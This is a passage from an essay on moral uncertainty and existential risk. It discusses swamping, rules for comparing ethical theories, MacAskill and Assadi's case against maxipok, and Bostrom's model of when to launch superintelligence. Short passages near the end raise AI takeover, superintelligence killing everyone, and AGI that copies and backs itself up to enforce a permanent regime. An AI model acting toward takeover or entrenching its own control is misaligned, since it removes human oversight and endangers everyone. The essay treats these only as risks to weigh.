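which is positive whenever *n* + 1 is greater than 24.75 × *s*. If *s* is 1, that takes 25 people or so. If *s* is a billion, it takes about 25 billion, and more people than that have already lived. Whatever value of *s* we choose, a large enough population makes the expected value positive, although we are 99% confident that the addition makes things worse. Greaves and Ord say that the total view "overpowers" its rivals, and others call this swamping. They show that it also swamps variable value theories and person-affecting views.

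The result also holds for extinction, for a slightly different reason. On the total view, the loss from extinction grows without limit as the possible future population grows. Some rival theories may favour an action that benefits living people and risks extinction, but only by an amount that stays below some fixed limit. Greaves and Ord use realistic numbers to compare the total view with a person-affecting view, giving welfare for living people the same value on both.

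In one example, humanity lasts another million years, with 7 billion people in each century, which makes 70 trillion future lives. People now alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare, equivalent to 7 million whole lives, to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. On the total view, this saves 700 million lives in expectation and sacrifices the equivalent of 7 million, a net gain of 693 million. On the person-affecting view, only the loss of 7 million counts. The gain is 99 times the loss, so the sacrifice is worth making if your credence in the total view is more than about 1% of your credence in the person-affecting view.

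The ratio is far larger for settling space. Greaves and Ord imagine 100,000 colonies, each lasting 200,000 years with a tenth of the Earth's population and half its quality of life, in return for a 10% fall in living standards on Earth for a century. The total view favours settlement 100 million times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it.

These ratios depend on the facts as well as the ethics. With the background risk in Thorstad's example, humanity could expect to survive only nine more centuries. The sacrifice would then save 630,000 lives in expectation but be as bad as losing 7 million. Even total utilitarians should reject it, so their theory would no longer swamp those that oppose the sacrifice.

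Credences in several critical-level views combine into credence in a single one, so the total view does not always determine the ranking. For example, 40% credence in the total view, whose critical level is zero, and 10% in a view with a critical level of 10 have the same effect as 50% in a view with a level of 2. If most future lives would fall below the combined level, a larger future population counts in favour of extinction. Greaves and Ord think future people's welfare will probably be well above it.

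They doubted that any other plausible theory could resist being swamped, because its opposition to the total view would have to grow without limit as the population grew. Rozendal replies that views which give suffering more weight than happiness do that. In a future where nine lives in ten have a welfare of 10 and the tenth has −10, for example, every ten people add 90 − 10 = 80 on the total view. If suffering has thirty times as much weight, they add 90 − 300 = −210. With 70% credence in the total view and 30% in the suffering-weighted view, the expected value is 56 − 63 = −7 for every ten people. Doubling the population doubles both terms, so the total stays negative.

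Even this result depends on how we compare value between the two views. I assumed that happiness has the same value on both. We could instead assume that suffering does, so that happiness counts for only a thirtieth as much on the suffering-focused view. Ten people then add 3 − 10 = −7 on that view, and the expected value is 56 − 2.1 = 53.9. Survival is now good in expectation, although neither the views nor the credences have changed.

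Mogensen finds a weakness in the swamping argument, which holds for any exchange rate *s* but only if *s* stays the same as the population grows. *Moral Uncertainty* shows how much this condition matters. If we match the average and total views in a world of one person, the total view decides almost every real choice, but if we match them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view does. When there is no fact about which match is right, choosing either seems to favor one view over the other.

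Variance normalisation avoids the problem by preventing swamping, at least in the "narrow" form that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively prefer, which is applied only to the available options. With two options, the better one scores 1 and the worse one −1 on every theory that doesn't rank them equally. The choice between adding and not adding the person therefore has the same stakes on the average view as on the total view, for every population. If you have 99% credence in the average view, you should not add the person. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that swamping is much harder to produce when we compare theories by their structure, and that it can occur only on some versions of that approach.

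Swamping therefore seems more secure when the theories being compared have an obvious common unit. The total and person-affecting views both count the welfare of people now alive, so there is little reason to compare them by variance instead. Because the total and average views lack such a unit, the calculation about the 0.1% sacrifice supports preventing extinction more strongly than the general theorem about averages does, even though the theorem looks more powerful.

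### Domination by extreme theories

If we weigh moral theories by expected value, a theory on which an act is infinitely wrong can decide what we should do even if we give it a credence of one in a billion. Suppose Doug could save ten lives by telling a lie that does somebody mild harm. He is 99% sure that utilitarianism is true and gives 1% credence to a view on which lying is infinitely wrong. Since 1% of infinity is still infinite, the expected value of lying is infinitely negative, and it would be the same if his credence were one in a trillion.

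Worse, Doug should also have some tiny credence in a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Each option is then infinitely bad in expectation. If he also gives some credence to views on which an option is infinitely right, its expected value is undefined. In either case, the rule no longer ranks his options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that ordinary decision theory has the same problem, because nobody can be certain that going to church won't lead to an infinitely good heaven. They expect the same solution to work for both. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks moral uncertainty is especially troublesome, but it doesn't solve Doug's problem.

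They suggest that we may also have chosen the wrong scale. The absolutist claims that lying is infinitely worse than failing to save a life. We can represent this by making the lie infinitely important, or by giving it ordinary importance and making the lives infinitesimally important. If Doug gives some credence to each representation, his small credence in absolutism no longer decides what he should do. Absolutism may also only rank options, without any measure of how much better one is than another.

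Theories that assign only finite values can also determine the ranking, even if we give them little credence, when they make the stakes large enough. Greaves and Ord consider a one-in-a-million credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun. No claim about how good it is should persuade us to do it. They compare this with "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed man asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any reward you name. You probably have some tiny credence that he is telling the truth, so if you name a big enough reward, handing over the wallet has a positive expected value. Most people would keep their wallets, but would still insure their homes against fires with well under a 1% chance of happening.

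Greaves and Ord think that preventing extinction is more like buying insurance. Given the state of population ethics, they doubt that an honest inquirer could have a credence much below 1% in the total and critical-level views. Most people already believe that extinction would be very bad, so a recommendation to prevent it is not shocking in the way that a recommendation to burn cats is.

Greaves and Ord are less comfortable with another consequence of following expected value across theories. You must accept a version of the repugnant conclusion, in which the larger population's lives are only just above your combined critical level, even if your credence in all the views that support it is minute. They concede that this looks more like Pascal's mugging and may count against the rule. They conclude that we should amend the rule for tiny probabilities of enormous stakes and keep it for other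 cases. Nobody has yet said exactly which cases the amendment should cover, which matters for risks that are themselves improbable.

Attitudes to risk are another case where a low credence can have a large effect. In Pettigrew's model, extinction came out better than survival by about 2 × 10¹² on Buchak's theory with *k* = 2, while survival came out better by about 10¹⁴ on ordinary expected value. Both approaches assign the same values to outcomes that are certain, so we can compare them directly. A credence of about 2% in ordinary expected value, with the rest in Buchak's theory, is enough to make survival the better option overall.

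Mogensen offers a further argument for people who think caution is allowed but not required. If Buchak is right that many attitudes to risk are rational, following ordinary expected value is rational. If the orthodox theory is right, it is the only rational option. So by following expected value, you avoid any chance of being irrational and lose nothing. The argument does not apply to the claim that we *must* be cautious on behalf of future people. Someone with some credence in that claim should be a little more cautious than someone who simply follows expected value.

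### Rules that avoid the common scale

A simpler rule, "my favourite theory", is to follow whichever theory you find most likely. You don't have to compare stakes across theories, and an extreme theory can't determine your choice unless you find it more likely than any other. But if you divide your credence among many theories, your favourite may have only 10%. The rule can then lead you to choose an option that you are 90% sure is much worse than another.

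If you act on the theory you have most confidence in, your choice can depend on how you count theories. Suppose Tracy must choose between a larger benefit distributed unequally and a slightly smaller one distributed fairly. She is 98% confident in prioritarianism and 2% confident in utilitarianism, but unsure how much extra weight the worse off should get. If we count each of 98 weights as a separate theory with 1% credence, utilitarianism becomes her favourite, although every version of prioritarianism favours the fair distribution. She should not have to ignore a view she is nearly certain of just because she has thought about it in more detail.

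"My favourite option" avoids this by selecting the option most likely to be right, so Tracy would choose the fair distribution. But the rule doesn't account for how much is at stake, so it favours a 51% chance of avoiding a trivial wrong over a 49% chance of avoiding a grave one.

The Borda rule, from voting theory, is meant for theories that only rank options. Under each theory, an option scores the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. These scores are then weighted by your credence in each theory and added up. The rule gives some credit to an option that every theory ranks second, but it ignores any information we have about how much better one option is than another, so MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use it only where that information is missing.

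A moral parliament replaces the calculation with an imagined negotiation. Each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it, and you act on what they decide after debating, making deals and voting. Delegates can concede issues that matter little on their theory to win support on those that matter more, so the parliament can respond to stakes without a common scale. For example, delegates for a person-affecting view might accept stricter rules on settling space, which would mostly affect people who don't yet exist, in return for more spending on healthcare now. But a theory with 51% of the seats could win every vote and would have no reason to make deals. A possible remedy is for delegates to negotiate as if the winning proposal would be drawn by lot, with each proposal's chance equal to its share of the vote.

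We can make this more exact with the mathematics of bargaining. We first specify a disagreement point, the outcome if the theories reach no deal. In the mathematician John Nash's standard solution, we measure how much each theory gains over that point, raise each gain to the power of our credence in the theory, multiply the results together, and choose the deal with the largest product. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a million multiplies the product for every deal by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. The drawback is that we have to choose the disagreement point ourselves, because the bargaining is imaginary and there is no real outcome of failed talks to use.

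### Three programmes

Suppose the foundation can fund one of three programmes: A reduces the risk of extinction, B reduces the risk of permanent tyranny, and C reduces the risk of vast suffering. The staff divide their credence among three views and score each programme under each view. The numbers are invented.

| View | Credence | A: extinction | B: tyranny | C: suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
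| Total | 0.40 | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Person-affecting | 0.35 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Suffering-focused | 0.25 | −50 | 20 | 120 |

A scores negatively on the suffering-focused view because survival allows more suffering. The next table gives the results of five rules.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | 100 | 70 | 20 | A |
| Raw expected value | 30.3 | 36.5 | 38.7 | C |
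| Range normalisation | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.25 | B |
| Variance normalisation | 0.30 | 0.39 | −0.68 | B |
| Borda rule | 0.30 | 0.70 | −1.00 | B |

Although the staff agree on every fact and credence, the choice of rule can send the money to any of the three programmes. Their favourite theory is the total view, so the first rule picks A however they divide the other 60% of their credence. Raw expected value picks C because the suffering-focused view contributes 30 of C's 38.7 points, even though C comes last on views with a combined credence of 75%.

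That result depends on the assumption that a point on one view is worth the same as a point on another, which we may not know. If the staff multiply the suffering-focused scores by 0.8, the totals become 32.8, 35.5 and 32.7, and B wins. If they multiply by 0.5 instead, A wins with 36.6. So raw expected value can also favour any of the three, depending on a scaling factor that the theories don't provide.

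Variance normalisation ranks B first. On the total view, the three scores average 63.3 and have a standard deviation of 33.0, so A becomes (100 − 63.3) / 33.0 = 1.11, B becomes 0.20 and C becomes −1.31. The new scores for A, B and C are 0.39, 0.98 and −1.37 on the person-affecting view, and −1.15, −0.14 and 1.29 on the suffering-focused view. Weighted by the credences, B scores 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.98 − 0.25 × 0.14 ≈ 0.39. The person-affecting view's scores were too small to make much difference to the raw totals, but after normalisation that view is the main reason B wins.

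B also does well in a parliament. With 100 seats, A would be the first choice of 40 delegates, B of 35 and C of 25. A would win a simple vote on first choices, but in head-to-head votes B would beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 75 to 25. If the delegates failed to agree and each group spent its share of the budget on its favourite programme, with results proportional to spending, the outcome would be worth 69.5 on the total view, 7.2 on the person-affecting view and 17 on the suffering-focused view. Spending everything on B would be worth 70, 10 and 20. Every group would do better if the whole budget went to B, so they have good reason to agree to that.

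The Nash solution differs only slightly, giving about 98% of the money to B and 2% to A. If nobody would spend anything when bargaining fails, it instead gives about 82% to B and 18% to C. B gets most of the money either way, but whether the rest goes to preventing extinction or suffering depends on what we assume would happen if bargaining failed.

None of this shows that foundations should concentrate on tyranny. B wins because the numbers assumed here make it fairly good on every view, and readers who doubt that can substitute their own. If the credences were instead 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, variance normalisation would choose A by 0.44 to 0.37.

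Adding a low-ranked option can even change which programme comes first. Suppose programme D is a network of shelters paid for by crushing taxes on people now alive, with scores of 60, −50 and 20 on the three views. D comes last under variance normalisation, with −0.67. But it widens the spread of scores on the person-affecting view so much that, after normalisation, B's small advantage over A on that view almost disappears. A now wins by 0.42 to 0.32, so the foundation should switch from preventing tyranny to preventing extinction, even though the only change is the addition of an option it would reject.

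MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord know that their method has this feature and are unsure how serious it is. We could avoid it by normalising over every conceivable option instead of only those being considered, but this "broad" version would be very hard to use because nobody can list all those options or find the variance of their values. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also assign each option a size, so that splitting one programme into two almost identical ones does not change the result. That does not help with D, which is a genuinely different programme. The foundation could try several lists of options and be wary of any ranking that changes with them.

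In real cases, much of the effort goes into working out how each theory scores the options. Rozendal, for example, argues that even someone who thinks the future would be worse than extinction might have reason to support reducing extinction risk. Most things that could kill everyone, such as an engineered pandemic, could also cause a disaster that most people survive, and Rozendal expects such disasters to make the long-term future worse. If they are much more likely than extinction, preventing pandemics could be good on balance, even on a suffering-focused view.

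In the foundation's table, that would raise A's lowest score. If the side benefits brought it from −50 to −15, A's raw expected value would be 39.1, just above C's 38.7. The staff would change their minds about which risk to reduce because they had learned something about pandemics, even though their doubts about ethics had not changed.

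## Whether preventing existential catastrophe should be the only aim

The foundation's three programmes all aim to prevent disasters. It could instead try to make a good future better, for example by working out fairer rules for dividing up other star systems. Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, excludes such work because it treats a barely acceptable future and a superb one as equally good.

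Bostrom (2003) similarly concluded in *Astronomical waste* that utilitarians should focus on safety rather than on developing technology as fast as possible. Faster development seems valuable because an enormous number of worthwhile lives go unlived until humanity settles space. But he estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, since ten million years is only 1% of a billion-year future.

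Bostrom offers the rule only as an aid to setting priorities among acts that come from an impersonal concern for humankind. He thinks such priorities matter because altruism is too scarce to waste on projects that merely feel good. He says the rule is "not a principle of absolute validity", since there are clearly moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the principle of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Nobody can eliminate existential risk completely, because a change in the structure of empty space might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach us at any moment. The worst possible outcome of every action is therefore imminent extinction, so maximin would imply that we should all enjoy ourselves while we can.

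### The world government

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, agreed that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously but denied that this is a reason to focus only on existential risk, since many other actions might affect that potential too. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop the objection in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026.

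They compare each action with a baseline in which you waste the time or money. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe at the baseline, and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With the action, these become *P*′ and *K*′. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the action improves expected value by

(*P*′ − *P*) × *K* + *P*′ × (*K*′ − *K*)

The part before the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is its "trajectory impact", which comes from changing how good the future will be if no catastrophe occurs. Because the formula gives every catastrophe the value 0, it leaves out the value of making a catastrophic future less terrible, which matters a great deal to people worried about suffering risks.

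In their main example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, so a person following Maxipok would choose it. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 95 with it. The existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5, for a net loss of 4.

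Bostrom could accept this as an exception, since he never claimed that the rule always gives the right answer. He could also question whether the rule would give the wrong answer in a more realistic case. A government with so much control might turn into a permanent tyranny, and if it raised the chance of that by more than one percentage point, maxipok would rule it out too. The example counts against maxipok because the loss is certain and fairly mild. It also depends on the size of the risk, since the government would be worth the loss if terrorists had more than a 5% chance of killing everyone.

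People could know exactly how the government would rule and still disagree about whether the future would be 5% worse. Suppose we have credence *c* in a view on which losing freedom and diversity makes the future 5% less valuable, and the rest in a view on which it makes no difference to the future's value. If a free future is worth 100 on both views, the government has an expected value of 100 − 5*c* and its absence has an expected value of 99. The government is therefore the worse choice whenever *c* is above 20%, for example when we are 75% sure that nothing valuable would be lost.

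That threshold changes if the future is not equally valuable on the two views. If ten times as much is at stake on the view that freedom doesn't matter, we should reject the government only if our credence that freedom matters is above about 71%. If a tenth as much is at stake, a credence above about 2.4% is enough.

More extreme doubts can change what maxipok itself recommends. Suppose we give 2% credence to a view on which a future without political freedom is almost worthless. If moral doubt is itself a source of risk, as Bostrom argues, the government creates a 2% existential risk when it ends political freedom to remove a 1% risk.

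### Two clusters of futures

Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi use the term "dichotomy" for the stronger claim that likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, with little in between, and that nothing we do can move the future outside these two clusters. If dichotomy is true, the main way to improve the future is to make a future in the high-value cluster more likely.

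Maxipok follows only if the clusters are very narrow. In the world-government case, the difference between futures worth 95 and 100 matters more than a one-point change in extinction risk, even though the two futures would look like one cluster on almost any graph. If the most we can do is reduce existential risk by one percentage point, we can safely ignore differences within the upper cluster only if they are much smaller than 1%. MacAskill and Assadi include a condition like this among the assumptions they grant to defenders of maxipok.

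Dichotomy looks doubtful at first, because a dictator with permanent control of the world might use that control to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything in between. There are three main ways to defend Dichotomy.

### Convergence on good values

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would keep moving closer to the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this account, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve something like 90%.

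One reason to expect this is that people who owned a galaxy might devote almost all of it to doing good, even if their wish to do good were weak. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 1,000 × ln(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on doing good. Each extra unit she spends on herself adds about 1,000/*x*, while each unit she spends on doing good adds 1. Once she has spent 1,000 units on herself, she therefore gets more satisfaction from spending the rest on doing good. With 2,000 units she gives away half, and with a million she gives away 99.9%.

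MacAskill and Assadi object that some selfish wishes are just as hard to satisfy. People might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect star systems. One person's wish to be the richest person alive can be satisfied, but if many people share it, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who want to do good may be wrong about what is good and, for example, build endless temples to their god. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might make sure he never learns it because he thinks it would change his mind.

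A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the essay, replies that mistaken but well-meaning people have reason to pool their evidence if they want to do whatever is right and are unsure what that is. Mathematical results about agreement suggest that their credences in moral theories would then converge, and so would the futures they tried to create. This would not work for people with fixed moral aims. For example, sharing information would not settle a dispute between someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows.

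The reply requires many people to have the motive that Weatherson regards as a kind of fetishism. The standard agreement theorem also assumes that people have the same prior probabilities, which is a strong assumption about ethics. Even if everyone agreed, they could agree on a mediocre future. The reply therefore gives some reason to expect future societies to be similar, but much less reason to expect them to be close to the best.

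### An upper limit on value

Dichotomy might also be true because a nearly ideal future is easy to achieve. On bounded total utilitarianism, a world's value rises with its total welfare but levels off below some limit. Suppose a world with total welfare *W* has value *W*/(*W* + 1). A future with 20 units of welfare then has a value of 0.95, and one with a thousand times more welfare has a value of 0.99995. Extinction leaves the value at 0, and nearly every prosperous future comes close to 1.

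Many people share the intuition that common-sense utopia is already close to the best future. A limit on value also avoids a problem raised by the St Petersburg game, in which somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who maximised expected value with no limit on value would pay any price to play.

This defence works only if the limit falls within a fairly narrow range. It must be low enough that most futures in which we survive come close to it, but not so low that we have nearly reached it already. If past and present lives had already brought the world to 95% of the limit, the whole future could add only the remaining 5%, and saving it would no longer be so important.

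Another difficulty is that the value of our actions depends on how well everyone else in the universe has fared, including ancient Egyptians and distant aliens. In an otherwise empty universe, adding 10 units of welfare is only 1.8 times as good as adding 1 unit (0.91 against 0.50). If the universe already contains 1,000 units, adding 10 is 9.9 times as good as adding 1. In a large enough universe, someone who believed in the limit should treat the value of our future as almost proportional to its size, and surviving futures would no longer cluster near the top of the range of value we could add.

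Like Moorhouse and MacAskill, MacAskill and Assadi think badness has no limit. They describe a future hell in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who live long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose we could use a technology that would either end this civilisation painlessly before the suffering began or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, which they find fairly plausible, we should use the technology only if the chance of enlarging the hell is below 10%.

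If badness has no limit, bad futures can be anywhere from slightly to astronomically bad, so they need not form a cluster. Unlimited badness also makes it hard to say that survival is good. MacAskill and Assadi count about 10²² star systems within reach. If common-sense utopia, which needs only one system, is close to the upper limit on how good a future can be, a hell that filled them all would be about 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. A probability of that hell above one in 10²² would then make human survival bad in expectation, so if this view supports maximising anything, it supports maximising the chance of extinction.

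A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that large numbers of future people would live such lives, because people who would rather die could end their own lives. The commenter makes an exception for suffering created to threaten altruists. The argument makes hell less likely only if its victims are free to die, and it would have to make us almost perfectly certain that hell won't happen to get the probability below one in 10²². Defenders of the limit could say that we should ignore probabilities that small. But they wanted a limit partly to stop tiny chances of enormous value from deciding everything, and without a similar limit on badness, tiny chances of enormous suffering will do the same.

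### Uses of resources far better than the rest

The remaining defence does not depend on convergence or a limit. Suppose the best way to use a given amount of matter and energy produces over a thousand times as much value as ordinary good uses do. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best product "valorium". If only pleasure matters, for instance, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. Any civilisation that doesn't produce valorium then achieves almost nothing compared with one that does.

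They warn that the worthlessness of almost all possible arrangements of matter does not show that almost all likely ones are worthless. Hardly any possible arrangements are working cars, for example, yet manufacturers make cars routinely. Future people will choose how to use resources, and many of them will be trying to produce something good.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical quantity, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do the same. These findings are compatible if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience while some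 kinds are far better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but still vastly better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to imagine ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives, and whether they would give those years up for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten years of neutral experience otherwise. Most people probably would not, but that could just be caution. A second version of the question therefore removes the risk by offering three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so readers who still prefer the ten good years probably don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best experiences of their lives.

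Defenders can reply that we are bad at imagining such experiences because we did not evolve to have them. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, but nothing that happens within minutes can improve those chances by as much. This would explain why it is easier to cause humans terrible pain than rapturous joy. Minds with a different history might be able to feel joy as intense as our worst agony. MacAskill and Assadi accept the point but remain agnostic about the defence, though they treat it more favourably than the idea of a limit on value.

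### Dividing the universe

MacAskill and Assadi argue that even if valorium is possible, different groups may control different parts of space, and only some of them may produce it. The future could then achieve any fraction of the best possible value. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, valorium producers will control 30% of all resources. Ignoring what everyone else produces, the expected value of the future is 27% of the best possible. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.3 points to the expected value, while raising the producers' share by one point adds 0.9. A small change in who controls space could therefore matter more than a small reduction in existential risk, though it might also be harder to bring about.

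One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks that division could support dichotomy if there were a vast number of groups, because the differences between them would average out. Suppose the groups are equal in size and each has an independent 30% chance of producing valorium. The share of resources that goes to valorium then has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points with four groups, but less than half a point with 10,000. With that many groups, almost every surviving future would be about equally good, so surviving until the division would matter most.

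This is a good reason to think the outcome would be predictable, but we might still be able to change it. The groups would all descend from one civilisation. If better education or better moral arguments before the division raised each group's chance from 30% to 31%, the average would rise by one percentage point, however many groups there were.

Another commenter defends a weaker form of dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that take us away from the best futures leave us with less than a tenth of the value we could have had. Preventing them would then be part of preventing existential catastrophe. The commenter allows for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not. If these are rare, following maxipok will usually lead to the same choices as trying to prevent bad lock-ins.

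### Moral doubt about dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi think that uncertainty about these questions counts against dichotomy. Suppose we have 50% credence that every likely future is worth either 0 or 100, and 50% credence that futures are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Then we should expect a 25% chance that the future will be worth between 25 and 75, which is too high for dichotomy to hold for our overall expectations.

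This argument assumes that 100 represents the same amount of value on both views. If the best future is worth 10,000 on the dichotomous view and only 100 on the other, every future on the second view falls within the lowest 1% of the scale. Our expectations would then form two clusters again, despite our doubts. The argument therefore depends on an intertheoretic comparison. For each defence, MacAskill and Assadi consider whether more is at stake if it is correct.

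Someone might argue that societies will converge on good values only if objective moral truths exist, and that less is at stake if they don't. MacAskill and Assadi answer that people might ignore objective moral truths, so convergence could fail even if such truths exist. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* also doubts that less is at stake if there are no such truths, since many philosophers who reject moral realism still say that we should help the poor even if we did not want to.

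None of the usual methods of comparing theories makes the best future better if value has a limit than if it doesn't. But some of them do make the best future better if valorium exists. Suppose we treat something ordinary, such as stubbing a toe, as equally bad on every view. Then much more is at stake on a view where the best use of resources is a thousand times better than ordinary uses.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that this method would also give enormous influence to even more extreme views. Suppose ordinary uses of resources are worth 1, and consider four views about how good the best use is.

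| Value of the best use | Credence | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| 100,000 | 4% | 4,000 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 100 million |

The view we find least likely contributes almost all of the expected value, and a still more extreme view would contribute more. To avoid this, our credence in these views would have to fall at least as fast as the value rises, and MacAskill and Assadi do not think we know enough to be that confident. They conclude that such methods give too much weight to extreme views. This is a reasonable judgement about how to compare theories, but uncertainty alone does not establish it. Someone who accepted the comparison would face a stronger form of dichotomy and would have to rely on the division of resources to avoid maxipok.

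### Effects that last

MacAskill and Assadi point out that maxipok without dichotomy would not be supported by the view that everything except an existential catastrophe eventually stops mattering. People might hold this view because empires fall and ideologies fade, so perhaps the most we can do for the distant future is to make sure that it happens. But if everything short of extinction fades, so does a global tyranny, and we should only try to make sure that some civilisation of human origin survives. We would then have little reason to prevent an AI takeover, because a civilisation of machines that people had built would still be of human origin.

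They also think some effects will last. In their view, lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction, and it could happen in two main ways. One involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly everything the human mind can. People could give such a system a constitution to enforce. Unlike a human official, the system could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places and compare its current goals with its original ones. If a single power ruled the world, it could use such systems to keep its laws in force indefinitely.

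The other involves the settlement of space. Star systems may be easy to defend, even against a much richer attacker, because they are so far apart and hard to target precisely. Defenders could shield themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Whoever first settled a star system could then keep it, so the initial division of space might be permanent.

Temporary events could decide who benefits from these technologies. A dictator might secure power for only ten years, use that time to find ways to stay for another twenty, and still be in office when AGI arrived. MacAskill and Assadi therefore think that whether today's most powerful countries remain democracies could matter for the whole future.

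A commenter on *Against Maxipok* questions how stable even an AI regime would be. New evidence could change what the system does to achieve its goals, and new experiences could change the meanings of the concepts it uses to understand those goals. A law about "persons" might cover very different beings after a million years. Rational agents also sometimes have reason to act at random, which could eventually allow people to escape the regime. These are serious doubts about whether one set of values could last for billions of years, because backups would protect a constitution's wording better than its interpretation. They are less relevant to the division of space, because a group can keep its territory while its values change.

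We can take an effect into account without being certain that it will last. In the world-government case, suppose the loss of freedom has a probability *q* of being permanent and would otherwise be too brief to matter. The expected loss is then 5*q*, so the government is still the worse choice if *q* is above 20%. If we are also unsure whether freedom matters, we multiply the two probabilities. If each is 50%, the expected loss is 1.25 and we should reject the government. If each is 40%, the expected loss is 0.8 and we should accept it.

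### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi would replace the single aim of preventing existential catastrophe with a broader category of "grand challenges". These are events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Cutting the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would make about that much difference. The category includes many existential risks, but also the design of the first global government, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of other star systems.

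Some of their proposals would preserve option value by delaying irreversible decisions. Governments could temporarily ban space settlement, for instance, or require states to renew important treaties at regular intervals. Other proposals would improve whatever does become permanent, by sharing power over AGI among several countries and companies, or by encouraging moral debate beforehand.

Commenters on *Against Maxipok* object that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by how often it is good advice compared with other rules that people could realistically follow. A case in which it fails does not show that another rule works better. One commenter adds that MacAskill and Assadi do not directly argue that people who pursued their broader aims would do more good than people who followed maxipok. This criticism is fair, because a threshold of 0.1% can identify problems big enough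 to consider, but people have little experience of improving the rules for other galaxies, and we also need to know which problems we can do something about.

Another commenter thinks maxipok is easier for people with different values to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should become permanent. Groups that set out to improve the future might therefore be tempted to act without everyone else's consent. This objection is strongest against attempts to decide what becomes permanent. Rivals who disagree about values may still agree to postpone such decisions, because each has reason to fear that another would make them.

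### When only existing people count

Both sides of this debate care about the distant future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead examines when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if only people now alive counted. He compares the decision to a patient's choice about risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine.

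In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing, and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, it kills everyone at once. With a probability *x* of disaster, launching it immediately increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

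which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If success would give people only 20 more years, the threshold would be about 33%.

People might also wait for the technology to become safer. Suppose the risk of disaster is now 50% and falls by a tenth each year, while existing people have about a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of waiting. On Bostrom's formula, they should wait about nine years and then launch, although there would still be a 19% chance that everyone would die.

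The advice is very different if future generations count as much as we do. Delay then does very little harm in itself, and the main reason to hurry is that something else might wipe humanity out first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year until the launch and zero afterwards, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the risk from the launch itself has fallen to 0.9%. Many people alive today would die during the extra wait, but a long future would be more likely.

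| Who counts | Best time to launch | Remaining risk of disaster | Chance of a long future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | After about 9 years | 19% | 81% |
| Future generations too | After about 38 years | 0.9% | 95% |

(The chance of a long future includes the 0.1% annual risk in both rows.)

Bostrom argues that people should wait longer for AGI if they value extra years less as their lives get longer, and a shorter time if we give priority to the worst off, who include the old and the sick. He also expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system. He therefore suggests developing AGI quickly and then being ready to pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular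 policy.

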